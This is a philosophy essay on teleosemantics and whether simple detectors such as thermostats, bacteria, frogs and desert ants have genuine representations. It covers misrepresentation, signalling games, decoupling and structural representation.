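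Millikan finds the splash's content by starting with the consumer's function. The function of diving is to get beavers out of danger. On the past occasions when diving did this, and so helped to preserve the response, there had to be danger at the time and place of the splash. The splash's content is therefore that there is danger here and now. If a beaver slaps its tail at a drifting log, the splash is false, and the others waste energy by diving. In general, a state misrepresents when it occurs without the condition that must hold for its consumer's response to do its job in the way natural selection favoured.

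Diving also requires water and gravity, but the splash does not represent them. Several of Millikan's interpreters explain this by saying that a signal represents only the conditions specific to it. Gravity is there whether or not a beaver slaps its tail, whereas danger usually isn't.

Many signals belong to a family in which a rule pairs each signal with a state of the world. A honey bee returning from a nectar source performs a waggle dance, and the length and direction of its run correspond to the distance and direction of the nectar. Errors in such a system can be measured. If the dance corresponds to nectar 500 metres away but the nectar is 300 metres away, the dance is wrong by 200 metres.

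None of this requires the consumer to learn or be able to notice a mistake. If a thermostat can have functions at all, its furnace does its job of warming a cold room only when the room is cold. Closing the contact in a warm room is then an error, even though nothing in the thermostat could detect it.

Functions of this kind depend on history, so the possibility of error does too. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself formed by a chance collision of particles. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on standard teleosemantics his inner states have no content, even though Davidson's friends could not tell the two apart. A beaver formed by the same sort of accident would dive at every splash, but on this view nothing inside it could be true or false. Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander reply that it is a mistake to think Swampman has thoughts, much as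 it would have been a mistake in 1700 to think there could be water without H₂O. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by defining a trait's function as what *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever its past, so the accidental beaver can be wrong from its first moment.

### Bacteria in the wrong hemisphere

Some ocean bacteria cannot live in water that contains oxygen. They have magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards as it points north, so a bacterium that swims north along it reaches the oxygen-free sediment on the sea floor. South of the equator the field slopes upwards as it points north. If someone moved a northern bacterium there, the same reflex would take it up into oxygen-rich water, where it would die.

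This looks like an error in a very simple creature. Dretske, who introduced the example into philosophy in 1986, also considered a bacterium that someone lures upwards with a bar magnet. He was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", but decided that the bacterium was not a clear case. Natural selection favoured magnetosomes that follow the magnetic field and, by doing so, guide the bacterium to oxygen-free water. The bacterium is mistaken if the alignment of its magnetosomes represents the direction of oxygen-free water, but not if it represents only the direction of the magnetic field.

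| Possible content of the alignment | At home | Near the bar magnet | In the other hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-free water is this way | True | False | False |
| The Earth's magnetic north is this way | True | False | True |
| The magnetic field here points this way | True | True | True |

On the last reading, the bacterium is never wrong unless its magnets are faulty. Another sensor would not help. If the bacterium could also find the sediment by swimming away from light, its inner state might represent "magnetic north or dim light". In 1986 Dretske tried to solve this by requiring that a creature be able to learn. If it can keep learning new signs of the same thing, no fixed list of signs can be the content of its inner state. The inner state of a bacterium with fixed responses would then have no determinate content, so the bacterium could not misrepresent anything. As the Stanford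 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the requirement also seems to rule out error in inborn perception, which is hard to believe, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

Millikan can explain what the bacterium's alignment represents without appealing to learning. Swimming serves its function only if there is oxygen-free water ahead, and alignment with a magnetic field has never by itself kept a bacterium alive. On this view, the alignment represents the direction of oxygen-free water, and the displaced bacterium gets that direction wrong.

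It is less clear that the bacterium contains a producer and a consumer. The Earth's field turns the magnets, and the whole cell with them, as it turns a compass needle, and the tail pushes the cell in whatever direction it faces. The tail would work the same without the magnets, so it does not seem to respond to them, whereas the cricket's motor system does respond to the nerve cell AN2. Many real magnetic bacteria also sense oxygen and adjust their swimming to it, which would be a better candidate for a signal. The philosophers' simplified bacterium is a good example of behaviour that goes wrong in a new place, but it is doubtful whether any representation goes wrong too.

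### Fly, food or small dark thing?

The producer and consumer are more obvious in a frog. The cells in its visual system that fire for both flies and pellets send a signal to its prey-catching system, which shoots out the tongue. The signal is wrong about the pellets if it means that there is a fly or some food, but right if it means that there is something small, dark and moving.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot decide between these readings. Suppose, unrealistically, that every fly near the frog is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly. Then a frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small dark moving things, and benefits equally under either description. We can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, and content that depends on which description we choose is not a natural fact about the frog.

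Dropping Fodor's assumption still leaves another source of indeterminacy. The detector's response to small dark moving things helped the frog catch them, which fed the frog and so helped it survive and breed. Natural selection favoured the detector for this whole chain of effects, which involves both the prey's appearance and its nutritional value.

Millikan argues that the frog's signal means "food". The function of the prey-catching system is to feed the frog, which it can do only if the signal coincides with food, so the signal is false when a pellet causes it. Critics reply that this standard makes the content too specific. An infected fly does the frog no good, nor does a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan answers that the signal could mean this only if the visual system were sensitive to something that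 carried all this information, and that nothing does. This restriction is sensible, but it makes content depend on the signal's producer as well as its consumer, and it is unclear whether her original theory allowed for this.

Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with an imaginary species called the kimu. A mutation makes some of them enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things produce in a kimu represents the absence of snorf. Yet if someone planted a red flag among snorf, the kimu would walk towards it. Millikan accepts the result and points out that what a state represents need not be what causes it.

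According to Neander, the frog's signal means that something small, dark and moving is present. Natural selection can favour a visual system only for sensitivities that it has, and a frog's eyes are not sensitive to nutritional value. Her theory also explains why the signal is about the object rather than the light it reflects: the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object. On this view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake. Error is still possible, since a frog with a damaged thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Neander adds that this content fits vision science, where researchers generally hold that animals represent the surface features of objects before anything deeper.

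Nicholas Agar combines the candidates into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez argues for something like "fly", because the natural kind explains why a fly's looks and food value go together. Dennett, and more recently Bergman, accept that there may be no exact answer. Bergman compares this indeterminacy to vagueness and suggests that the indeterminacy explains why philosophers still disagree about the frog.

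The choice affects what counts as an error in a machine. For example, a garden light's function might be to light the path for visitors, and it might switch on when its sensor detects moving warmth. If a passing cat sets it off, the sensor's signal is false on Millikan's approach, because there is no visitor, even though every part is working properly. On Neander's approach the signal is true, because something warm did move, and it would be false only if a fault or unusual conditions triggered it. Any report of how often such a system misrepresents the world therefore depends on a theory of its content.

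### "Danger" and "flee"

The signals discussed so far describe the world, but they also lead directly to action. Millikan calls states that do both pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her first example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call's job is to bring her chicks to eat, so it means "come here now and eat". It can do that job only if there is food, so it also means "here's food now". The description is false if there is no food, and the chicks haven't followed the instruction if they stay where they are.

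A state that both describes the world and directs action is simpler than a belief combined with a desire. A belief that there is food across the yard leads to action only if the animal also wants food and can combine the two. A hen's food call needs no such inference, because her chicks respond to it directly. The state behind a simple reflex can also be of this kind, provided that it has a producer and a consumer with the right functions. When the AN2 neuron fires in a cricket, the signal means both that there is a bat and that the cricket should steer away.

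A signalling game, a kind of model that David Lewis introduced and Skyrms developed, shows why the two meanings are hard to separate. A predator is near half the time. A sender can see whether one is near and sends signal A or signal B to a receiver, which sees only the signal and either flees or stays. Both get 1 point if the receiver flees when a predator is near or stays when there is none, and 0 otherwise.

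The sender has four possible rules: always send A, always send B, send A only for a predator, or send B only for a predator. The receiver also has four: always flee, always stay, flee only on A, or flee only on B. Of the 16 combinations, 12 score 0.5 on average, because either the signal does not depend on the predator or the act does not depend on the signal. Two score 0, because the receiver does the opposite of what it should. The remaining two score 1. In one, the sender sends A only for a predator and the receiver flees only on A. In the other, B plays that role, so nothing about A itself makes it a warning. Skyrms showed that natural selection or trial-and-error learning can lead to such a system without anyone intending it.

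In the successful combination that uses A as the warning, sending A raises the probability that a predator is present from 50% to 100%, a change of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The probability that the receiver will flee rises by the same amount. The signal is related to the state in exactly the same way as it is to the act, so it can be read equally well as "danger" or "flee". Lewis proposed calling a signal a statement if the receiver has discretion over what to do, and a command if the sender has discretion over what to signal. In a reflex, neither has discretion, so the signal is neutral by his test.

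Mistakes do not show whether a signal is a report or an order. Suppose the sender sends signal A by accident and the receiver flees when there is no predator. We can say that A was false, or that A was a bad order the receiver obeyed. If the sender sends A when there is a predator and the receiver stays, we can say that A was true, or that the receiver disobeyed it.

One of the two readings is better when a signal is tied to a single danger but more than one act, or to a single act but more than one danger. Suppose that on receiving signal A, the receiver runs if its burrow is near and freezes if it is not, and that the burrow is near half the time. A then leaves no uncertainty about the danger but 1 bit about the act, so "danger" is the better reading. Now suppose that the sender sends A for both hawks and fires, which are equally common, and that the receiver always runs. A then leaves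 no uncertainty about the act but 1 bit about which threat is present, so "flee" is the better reading. The difference is one of degree, because running and freezing are both ways to protect oneself, and hawks and fires are both dangers.

A thermostat with a single threshold is like the original game, so its closed contact can equally well mean "it's cold" or "heat the room". In the thermostat with a stored bit, the furnace may be on or off at 68 degrees, so the position of the strip indicates the temperature but doesn't by itself determine what the furnace does. Even a small amount of memory can therefore make a state in a fixed system more like a description.

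Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states, then the core principles of teleosemantics imply that *all* representations are. This would be awkward for Millikan, who introduced the category of pushmi-pullyu states partly to distinguish simple signals from beliefs and desires. Varying the number of acts in the signalling game suggests that states do still differ in how many responses they can lead to, but Millikan's definition in terms of functions may not capture this difference.

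### Where to stop

A paramecium is a single-celled organism that swims by beating the hairs, or cilia, on its surface. When it bumps into something, its cilia bend, calcium flows into the cell, and the voltage across its membrane changes in the same way as in a firing nerve cell. It swims backwards briefly, then sets off again. In 1986 Fodor argued that paramecia have no mental representations. He wanted a principled way to separate systems that have representations from those that don't, because without one we might end up ascribing representations to paper clips.

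Fodor used laws of nature to distinguish systems that represent from those that don't. As *Locating representations in the brain* explains his argument, a law connects the bending of a paramecium's cilia with its reaction, and the paramecium can't help responding. It can respond only to properties lawfully connected to its inner states, while people can also respond to properties that aren't. There is no law of nature about crumpled shirts, yet a person can pick one out from a pile of laundry, or see it and do nothing. On Fodor's view, explaining this requires representations.

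The difficulty is that a person recognises a crumpled shirt through light, which affects the eye lawfully. If each later step in the brain is lawful too, we could explain the response using only properties that the laws cover. Fodor would say that this explanation misses that the person is responding to a *shirt*. But to know that this description is right, we seem to need to know already that the person represents shirts, which is what the test was meant to tell us.

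Fodor's criterion excludes the thermostat and the light-seeking vehicle, since temperature and brightness both appear in laws of nature, but it does not exclude every fixed system. A frozen image classifier that labels crumpled shirts meets one half of Fodor's contrast, because it responds to a property that appears in no such law, but fails the other half because it can't choose to ignore a picture.

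Teleosemantics implies the opposite about paramecia. Swimming backwards protects the cell from harmful obstacles, so the voltage change represents a harmful obstacle and is false when the cell backs away from food. Artiga defends this kind of result in *Liberal Representationalism*, arguing that teleosemantics is one of the best available theories of representation, that it counts many simple detectors as representations, and that critics have not given good reasons to reject this conclusion.

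One of their arguments is that representation explains nothing. Michael Rescorla, following Tyler Burge, says that biochemistry explains how magnetic bacteria steer, and that calling their alignment inaccurate adds nothing. Artiga replies that this assumes the biochemical and representational explanations are independent. If being a representation is just having a certain place between a producer and a consumer, then an explanation that mentions the producer and consumer already includes the representation, just as an explanation of rain in terms of H₂O already includes water.

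Critics also say that the theory counts too many things as representations. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases the hormone vasopressin, and the kidneys respond by returning more water to the blood. Vasopressin therefore seems to represent the state of the blood, and saliva might represent food to the digestive system. Artiga accepts hormones as representations, which biologists already describe as signals. To exclude cases like saliva, he suggests asking how the intermediate state helps its consumer. A dinner bell helps people only because there is food elsewhere, whereas food helps them directly. The strip in a thermostat passes this test because it switches on the heating rather than warming the room itself, and whether that helps depends on how cold the room is.

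In *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, Peter Schulte replies that the real explanatory challenge differs from the exclusion argument that Artiga attributes to him and others, and that Artiga has not met it. Artiga shows only that representation need not compete with function. Being within ten metres of a beaver is a physical property that doesn't compete with physics, but it explains very little. A liberal still has to show that grouping a frog's signal, a hormone and a belief together is useful.

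Artiga's best evidence for this comes from ants. Argentine ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect certain chemicals. In one experiment, researchers put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, and the workers carried 90% of the pupae to the refuse pile. Other ants, bees and termites may detect dead nestmates by different chemicals or by touch. Artiga argues that if we say these insects all represent dead nestmates, we can see what their reflexes have in common, which a list of chemicals would hide.

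Kim Sterelny and, in earlier work, Schulte contrast such ants with the piping plover, a shorebird that performs a distracting display when a predator approaches its nest. The plover responds to the predator's distance, its line of approach and how threatening it is, so it would still respond if the predator appeared in a somewhat different way. The ant responds to the chemical whether or not anything has died. Artiga says that if dead ants had smelled different, ants would have evolved to respond to a different cue. That is probably true, but it explains why the reflex exists, while the plover's sensitivity to different cues helps predict what the bird will do. Someone who knew only that the ants represented death would not have predicted what happened to the pupae.

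By Sterelny and Schulte's standard, a thermostat with one strip represents nothing about the room, because it detects temperature in only one way. A fire alarm that responds to smoke, heat or carbon monoxide comes closer to representing something, even though its rule is just as fixed. But the problem Dretske raised for a bacterium with two sensors also applies to the alarm, because its state could represent a fire or merely "smoke or heat or carbon monoxide".

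## Must a representation work without its stimulus, or be built like a map?

The fire alarm with three kinds of sensor can still detect a fire if one of them fails. Philosophers who take the demanding view of representation often look for this kind of independence, which they call decoupling. Ward sorts their proposals and finds that the term has more different meanings than philosophers usually notice. Other philosophers focus on how an inner state is built, and want a representation to have parts or values whose relations match relations in the world, as distances on a map match distances on the ground.

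Both demands are meant to exclude simple detectors, including those that evolved to guide behaviour. But neither explicitly requires learning, so a system with a fixed rule might meet them.

### What a state might be independent of

Ward summarises Burge's distinction between perception and the mere registration of information by the senses. A sensory state reflects only what is happening at the animal's receptors, whereas perception involves perceptual constancies, which let an animal represent a size, shape, colour, distance or motion as the same while its effects on the receptors vary.

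Take size. A rat 10 centimetres tall and 1 metre away takes up the same angle at the eye as a deer 1 metre tall and 10 metres away, about 5.7 degrees. If the deer comes to within 5 metres, its angle doubles. A state that depended only on the angle would be the same for the rat and the distant deer, and different for the distant deer and the near one. An animal with size constancy also uses cues to distance, because

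size = 2 × distance × tan(angle / 2).

A fixed rule can do this calculation without any memory. So the demand for constancy excludes only those fixed reflexes that depend on a single quantity at the receptors. The bimetal strip is one of these, since sunlight on the casing bends it as warm air does. If an engineer added a light sensor and a circuit that subtracted the sun's heating effect, the corrected signal would stay close to the room's temperature in sun and shade, and the rule would still be fixed.

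It is hard to say whether this thermostat would perceive the temperature in Burge's sense. Burge offers constancy as a rough guide rather than an independent test because, he says, explaining what a perceptual constancy is already requires the notions of representation and perception. So if we doubt that the corrected thermostat represents anything, we can equally doubt that its correction is a *perceptual* constancy.

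John Haugeland and Nico Orlandi require that a representation be able to occur when the thing it represents is absent, as when someone thinks of a bagel with no bagel in front of them. This requirement is weak if any absence counts, because every detector that ever misfires would meet it. Orlandi also requires that the representation guide what the system does and be independent of the causes and statistical cues in the present stimulus.

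Sterelny calls a state a "decoupled representation" if it tracks some part of the world but does not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. For example, an animal that knows where a pond is might go there to drink, or avoid it when predators are about. Ward points out that Sterelny intends this as a counterpart of belief, so requiring decoupling is a poor test of whether a simpler state represents anything. Ward's own version of decoupling also concerns behaviour, but it applies to states that direct action.

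In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that some tasks are "representation-hungry". Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, quotes Clark's later examples, such as planning next year's holiday and counting the windows of one's New York apartment while in Rome. In such cases the things being thought about may be absent, abstract or non-existent, so it seems that something in the brain must stand in for them. Morgan finds the same reasoning in John Locke, who argued that the mind must contain some sign of the things we remember and imagine, because the things themselves are not in it.

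### An ant on stilts

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* looks for food in flat parts of the Sahara that often have no landmarks. It may wander more than 100 metres, but once it finds food it runs straight home without retracing its route. It does this by path integration, keeping a running total of how far it has gone and in what direction. The ant gets its direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

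Suppose the ant takes a step of length *L* in direction θ, measured clockwise from north. Its distances east (*e*) and north (*n*) of the nest then change as follows:

e′ = e + L sin θ

n′ = n + L cos θ.

An ant that has gone 30 metres east and then 40 metres north has totals of 30 and 40. Its nest is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, in a direction 37 degrees west of south. The ant's nervous system must store these totals or something equivalent. The routine is unlearned, and the rule for updating the totals stays the same throughout the trip. The rule is stateful, like that of the thermostat with a stored bit.

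Biologists test the running total by moving the ant. Sommer and Wehner (2004), in *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*, trained ants to walk along a straight channel from their nest to a feeder, then caught them at the feeder and released them in a parallel channel. An ant moved this way runs in the direction that would have taken it home from the feeder. After about the right distance, it turns round and runs back and forth, searching for the nest. Because the nest is somewhere else, the ant cannot be following the sight or smell of it.

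Another experiment, in Tunisia, used the same method to find out how ants measure distance. The biologists caught ants at a feeder 10 metres from the nest. They glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, cut off the feet of others, and cut the legs of another group halfway up the shin. Each group had 25 ants. The biologists then released the ants in the parallel channel and recorded where they searched. Afterwards they returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again when they next came to the feeder.

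| Legs on the way home | Median distance run, after walking out on normal legs | Median distance run, after walking out on the altered legs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| On stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Feet removed | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Cut at mid-shin | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The results suggest that the ants measure distance by their strides. A normal stride was 13.0 millimetres long, so an ant took about 770 strides to reach the feeder. An ant with mid-shin stumps had strides of 8.6 millimetres, so the same number would take it 6.6 metres back. A fixed routine would produce the results in the last column even if the ants had not learned to use their new legs, because an ant with the same legs in both directions needs the same number of strides each way.

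The fit is worse for the ants on stilts. Their strides were 14.8 millimetres long, which predicts a run of 11.4 metres, well short of the actual 15.3. The biologists predicted 14.25 metres by assuming the ants walked at 0.48 metres per second, but the ants on stilts averaged only 0.29. A later analysis that allowed for stride frequency and body size reported better agreement. The direction of the error is therefore stronger evidence than its exact size. Other evidence favours strides too. Ants judge distance accurately when carrying loads, so they are not measuring effort, and in complete darkness, so they don't need to see the ground moving past.

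A memoryless reflex could not produce this behaviour, because two ants at the same spot under the same sky may need to run in different directions if one came from the north and the other from the east. On the way home, the ant's total guides it towards a nest it does not sense, so the total meets the demand that a state work in the absence of what it represents. Because the nest is absent but not abstract, finding it is the simplest kind of representation-hungry task.

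The total also shows some constancy. An ant's strides get longer as it walks faster, and the routine allows for this, so the same 10 metres can come out as 10 metres at different speeds. But the stilts show that the routine does not correct for a change in leg length halfway through a trip. Sterelny's demand is the hardest for the total to meet because, as far as these experiments show, the total sets only the ant's direction, the length of its run and where it starts searching, which are all parts of going home.

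Whether the ant's total is decoupled depends on what it represents. It could represent how many strides the ant has taken in each direction, in which case it is tightly coupled to its target on the way out, and the ant on stilts has made no mistake. But if it represents where the nest is, it works without its target, and the ant on stilts is wrong by about 5 metres. Teleosemantics favours the second reading, since adding up strides helped earlier ants only when it led them home. So we sometimes have to decide what a state would represent before we can use decoupling to decide whether it represents anything.

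### Is memory enough?

The thermostat's stored bit is also a memory, and its value depends on how cold or warm the room has recently been. If the ant's total represents the nest because it carries information about something no longer present, the bit might seem to represent an earlier cold spell.

The ant and the furnace use their stored information differently. The ant uses the total to get to the nest, which works because the total varies with where the nest is. The furnace's bit only steadies the switching, and the furnace doesn't have to do anything about the earlier cold spell. So if a state stands in for an absent thing, its value should vary with that thing as well as outlast it, and the system should use that value to deal with the thing.

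This also helps with a group of examples in Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*. Facchin uses a distinction from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. A state is weakly decoupled if its target is not currently acting on both the state and the mechanism that uses it, and strongly decoupled if the target has no causal contact with the system at all. Facchin argues that simple receptors can be decoupled in both ways.

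In a Braitenberg vehicle with a lamp on one side, only one sensor receives light. The dark sensor still affects the behaviour, because its lack of output keeps one wheel still and makes the vehicle turn. Facchin's strongest example is a 1990s robot with an evolved neural network, whose task was to track a moving target by sight. When the target was out of view, a touch receptor in the network fed its own noisy output back into itself, which set the robot spinning until the target came into view. The target was not touching the robot, and the cause of the spinning was inside the receptor.

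These cases meet Gładziejewski's definitions, but they differ from the ant. The vehicle's dark sensor is responding correctly to darkness on its side. The robot's noisy unit starts a search, but its noise does not vary with the target's location, so the robot would spin the same way whether the target was on the left or the right. An ant whose nest was in a different place would have a different total and would run in a different direction. Facchin does show that activity in the absence of a target is easy to produce, and that a definition of decoupling has to require more than that.

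### How finely should we count stimuli?

All versions of stimulus decoupling assume that we can tell whether a state responds to many stimuli or to one, but this seems to depend on how we describe the stimuli. A thermostat set to 68 degrees closes its contact at every temperature from 50.0 to 67.9. If we measure to the nearest tenth of a degree, that is one response to 180 stimuli, but we could also call it a response to a single stimulus, cold metal. For any fixed rule, we can group all the inputs that lead to a certain state and call the group one stimulus. Even a person recognising a face in any light would then be responding to one very complicated stimulus.

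One reply is to count stimuli by the physical quantities at the receptors. All 180 temperatures lie within one range of one quantity, and the strip responds to nothing else. In size constancy, no single quantity at the eye determines the state, because the same visual angle can produce different states and different angles can produce the same state. An objector could still claim that there is a single stimulus by combining the angle and the cues to distance into one quantity, but the only reason to choose that combination is that it matches the object's size, which is what the state was supposed to represent.

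Another reply is that experiments can show whether a system has more than one route to its response, whatever we call the stimuli. For example, if a fire alarm still responds to fires after an engineer disconnects its smoke sensor, it has another route. This test works well for separate sensors, but less well for a single eye whose signals mix immediately.

It may be better to give up on an overall count. Ward, discussing the behaviours through which a state can bring about an outcome, accepts that we can describe them finely or coarsely, because representations occur at many levels. Applied to stimuli, this point suggests that every claim of constancy should name what stays the same and what varies. For example, anyone can check the claim that the corrected signal follows the room's temperature when sunlight on the casing varies. But constancy then no longer separates all representing systems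 from all others, because the plain strip is also constant in some respects, such as bending by the same amount in dry and humid air of the same temperature.

The ant is less vulnerable to the objection. If two ants are released in the same grey channel under the same sky, one trained to a feeder at 5 metres and the other to a feeder at 10, they will run different distances. No description of what they sense at the moment of release explains the difference. The objector could say that the stimulus is the whole history of strides since the ant left the nest, and that the ant gives a fixed response to that history. Any stateful rule can be described this way. But many different histories lead to the same total. An ant that goes 40 metres north and then 30 metres east ends up with the same total as one that goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, or one that wanders to the same point.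 These histories share a sum, which on normal legs corresponds to the position of the nest.

### The groove in the toy car

The ant's total works partly because adding up strides mirrors moving across the ground. Some philosophers think a state is a representation because of this sort of match. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an animal with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head could try out actions there before risking them. Such a model need not look like what it models. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that works in the same way as the sea in the respects that matter.

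Ramsey, who regards receptors as causal relays, accepts that models of this kind are real representations. Morgan describes Ramsey's example of a toy car that has to drive along an S-shaped road. The car has an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and steers the wheels, so the car turns left and right where the road does. The car stays on the road because the groove matches the road's shape, and nobody has to read the groove for it to work. In Ramsey's terms, the groove meets the job description challenge because it mechanically does the job of a map.

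Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their parts so that relations between parts of one correspond to relations between parts of the other. On a map, for example, the dot for Paris is above the dot for Lyon because Paris is north of Lyon. A one-to-one pairing of this kind is an isomorphism. A homomorphism also allows several parts of one system to correspond to a single part of the other.

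Matching structure alone cannot make something a representation. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that resemblance runs in both directions and that everything resembles itself, but a city does not represent its map, and a map doesn't usually represent itself. Matching structures are also very common. Morgan notes that a map of the New York subway might match the connections among some group of cells in your brain. Ramsey answers that what a structure models depends on what we are trying to explain. If we are explaining how a rat gets home, its inner map is of its surroundings. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until scientists studied rats.

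The psychologist C. Randy Gallistel gives a better answer. He requires that the inner system have the same structure as something outside it, that causal relations between the two produce and maintain the match, and that the inner system guide behaviour towards that outside thing. A rat's map meets these conditions for the rat's surroundings, but not for a group of stars that happens to have the same layout.

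Morgan argues that receptors also meet the conditions. A bimetal strip bends further as the temperature changes, so the order of its bends matches the order of the temperatures. The temperature causes the match, and the strip controls the furnace. Even a device with two states has a simple structure. The oil light on a dashboard has only "on" and "off", but Morgan says it is as much a measuring instrument as a fuel gauge, though it makes fewer distinctions. If Morgan is right, Gallistel's and Dretske's theories describe the same thing, and Ramsey can't accept structural representations while rejecting receptors.

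This seems right about Gallistel's theory, but it fits the toy car less easily. The road has no effect on the groove, so if someone straightened the road, the groove would keep its shape and the car would drive off the edge. The groove is supposed to work without any signal from the road, whereas a thermostat is broken if its strip doesn't respond to the temperature. A second toy car might have a feeler on each side and turn away whenever a feeler touches the kerb. It would follow the same road, and many others, without containing anything shaped like a road. Ramsey's distinction between models and receptors fits these two cars well, even if it is hard to state in general. The ant has something of both, since its strides keep changing the total on the way out, but it heads back to the nest without any signal from the nest.

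One could try to save the distinction by requiring structural representations to work offline too, without contact with their targets. Morgan replies that plant clocks meet this requirement. Most living things have circadian clocks, chemical cycles of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the day. In the mallow *Lavatera cretica*, the clock turns the leaves during the night to face where the sun will rise, and can do so for several days without sunlight. Cress plants of the genus *Arabidopsis* use their clocks to prepare chemical defences for the time when insects feed. These clocks have a structure that matches the day, guide what the plant does, and work while the sun is absent. By contrast, a Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived in darkness for millions of years has a 47-hour cycle that no longer responds to daylight, and Morgan says it represents nothing on either theory.

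Morgan concludes that matching structure and offline use are not enough for *mental* representation, the kind involved in remembering or planning a holiday. He does not conclude that plants have minds. His argument leaves open whether the plant's clock or the ant's total is a simpler kind of representation.

### Does the structure do any work?

Gładziejewski proposed the most demanding account of structural representation, based on how people use maps. A state must have the same structure as its target, the system must use that structure to guide its actions, the state must be decouplable from the target, and the system must be able to detect when the state is in error. A rat can use its map to plan a route in advance and can revise the map when a route fails. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend these conditions as sufficient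 but not necessary for representation, so a state that fails them might still represent in some other way.

The second condition seems to exclude the thermostat. Imagine one that heats a cold room, does nothing in a mild one and turns on a fan in a hot one. Now we replace its strip with one that is shortest in a mild room, longer in a hot room and longest in a cold one. The lengths no longer follow the order of the temperatures, but if we rewire the device so that each length leads to the right action, it works as well as before. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski conclude that the match between lengths and temperatures played no part in making the thermostat work.

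Facchin answers that the match in temporal order cannot be scrambled. If the room goes from cold to mild to hot, the strip must go through the corresponding states in the same order, or the device will turn on the fan in a cold room. Every working receptor therefore depends on a structural match of at least this kind. This is true but adds little, because the strip's wrong state at the moment the fan comes on explains the mistake without any mention of its earlier or later states.

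The ant is a clearer example of a system that uses structure. Suppose we shuffled the patterns of nerve activity that store the different totals. To make the ant work as before, we would have to rewire both its legs to suit the new patterns and all the ways a stride changes one total into the next. A stride east followed by a stride north would then again lead to the same state as a stride north followed by a stride east. This would restore the structure, because it lies in how the states follow from one another, as it does in Kelvin's tide predictor.

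The ant probably fails the condition about error, however. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* explains that small errors in direction, distance or addition can leave an ant some way from its nest, a tiny hole in the ground. The ant makes up for these errors by searching. But the ants on stilts also ran their full distance before they searched, which suggests that the search starts when the total runs out, not when the ant detects a mistake in it.

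Facchin thinks that even all four conditions are not enough, and gives the example of a smoke alarm on a ceiling. Fires in the building also produce heavy toxic fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out and never reach the alarm. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the alarm is ringing and keeps it ringing afterwards. If each minute of fire produces fumes that take three minutes to clear, and adds enough charge for three minutes of ringing, then after a five-minute fire the alarm rings for another fifteen minutes, until the fumes have gone. The charge matches the amount of fumes and guides the alarm, but has no contact with the fumes.

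To meet the condition about error, the engineer adds a timer and a heat sensor. If the alarm sounds and the temperature doesn't rise within a set time, the timer turns the alarm off, because there was probably no fire. Facchin says the capacitor is still only a kind of battery. The timer doesn't change what the capacitor does, so it is hard to see how adding it could turn the capacitor into a representation.

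That is a good argument against making error detection essential. The rest of the example relies on our thinking of a capacitor as a store of energy. Suppose the alarm ran on mains electricity, and a counter recorded how many minutes the fire lasted, then counted down from three times that number. The counter would meet the same conditions, but we would no longer naturally call it a battery. An engineer explaining why it multiplied by three would have to mention the fumes. The counter would also closely resemble the ant's total, which builds up on the way out and runs down on the way home. Anyone who thinks the ant represents the distance to its nest has some reason to say the counter represents the fumes.

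Facchin also uses a real robot as an example. The robot compared the state of each of its senses with the state predicted from its other senses, and the differences drove its motors. It learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze, using an earlier touch as a cue. Facchin argues that its networks contained only receptors but met all four conditions. Ramsey could reply that these receptors had become parts of a model, and it is not obvious what would settle the disagreement.

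Maley argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that structural representation is just another name for analogue representation. In an analogue representation, a physical quantity varies with the quantity it represents. The liquid in a thermometer rises as the temperature rises, whereas the digits "70" on a screen are not physically greater than "68". A map seems much more complicated than a thermometer, but Maley treats thermometers as examples of the same kind, though often "one-dimensional" ones. *Structural and Analog Representation*, also by Maley, shows how to extend the simple account to the complex cases. If this is correct, a bimetal strip and a map both have structure, but in different amounts. Maley deliberately leaves aside whether structural representations are genuine representations.

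The idea of structural representation is meant to convince sceptics that some representations help to explain behaviour, and to convince liberals that simple detectors are not among them. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, distinguishes several ways of understanding the idea and argues that it is unclear whether any of them achieves these aims. The examples here suggest why. If matching structure is enough, the strip counts as a structural representation. If the system has to operate on the structure, as the ant does when it adds up its strides, the strip doesn't count, but the groove in the toy car might not either, because it only guides a rudder from one end to the other.

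## What is control without representation?

Calling a state a causal mediator is mostly a way of denying that it is a representation. If control can work without representation, it should be possible to build an example and explain how it works. The usual candidates are Braitenberg's vehicle, Watt's governor and Brooks's robots. Each is supposed to behave in ways that suit its surroundings through constant contact with them, without a map, a plan or a stored description.

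### Two wires and a lamp

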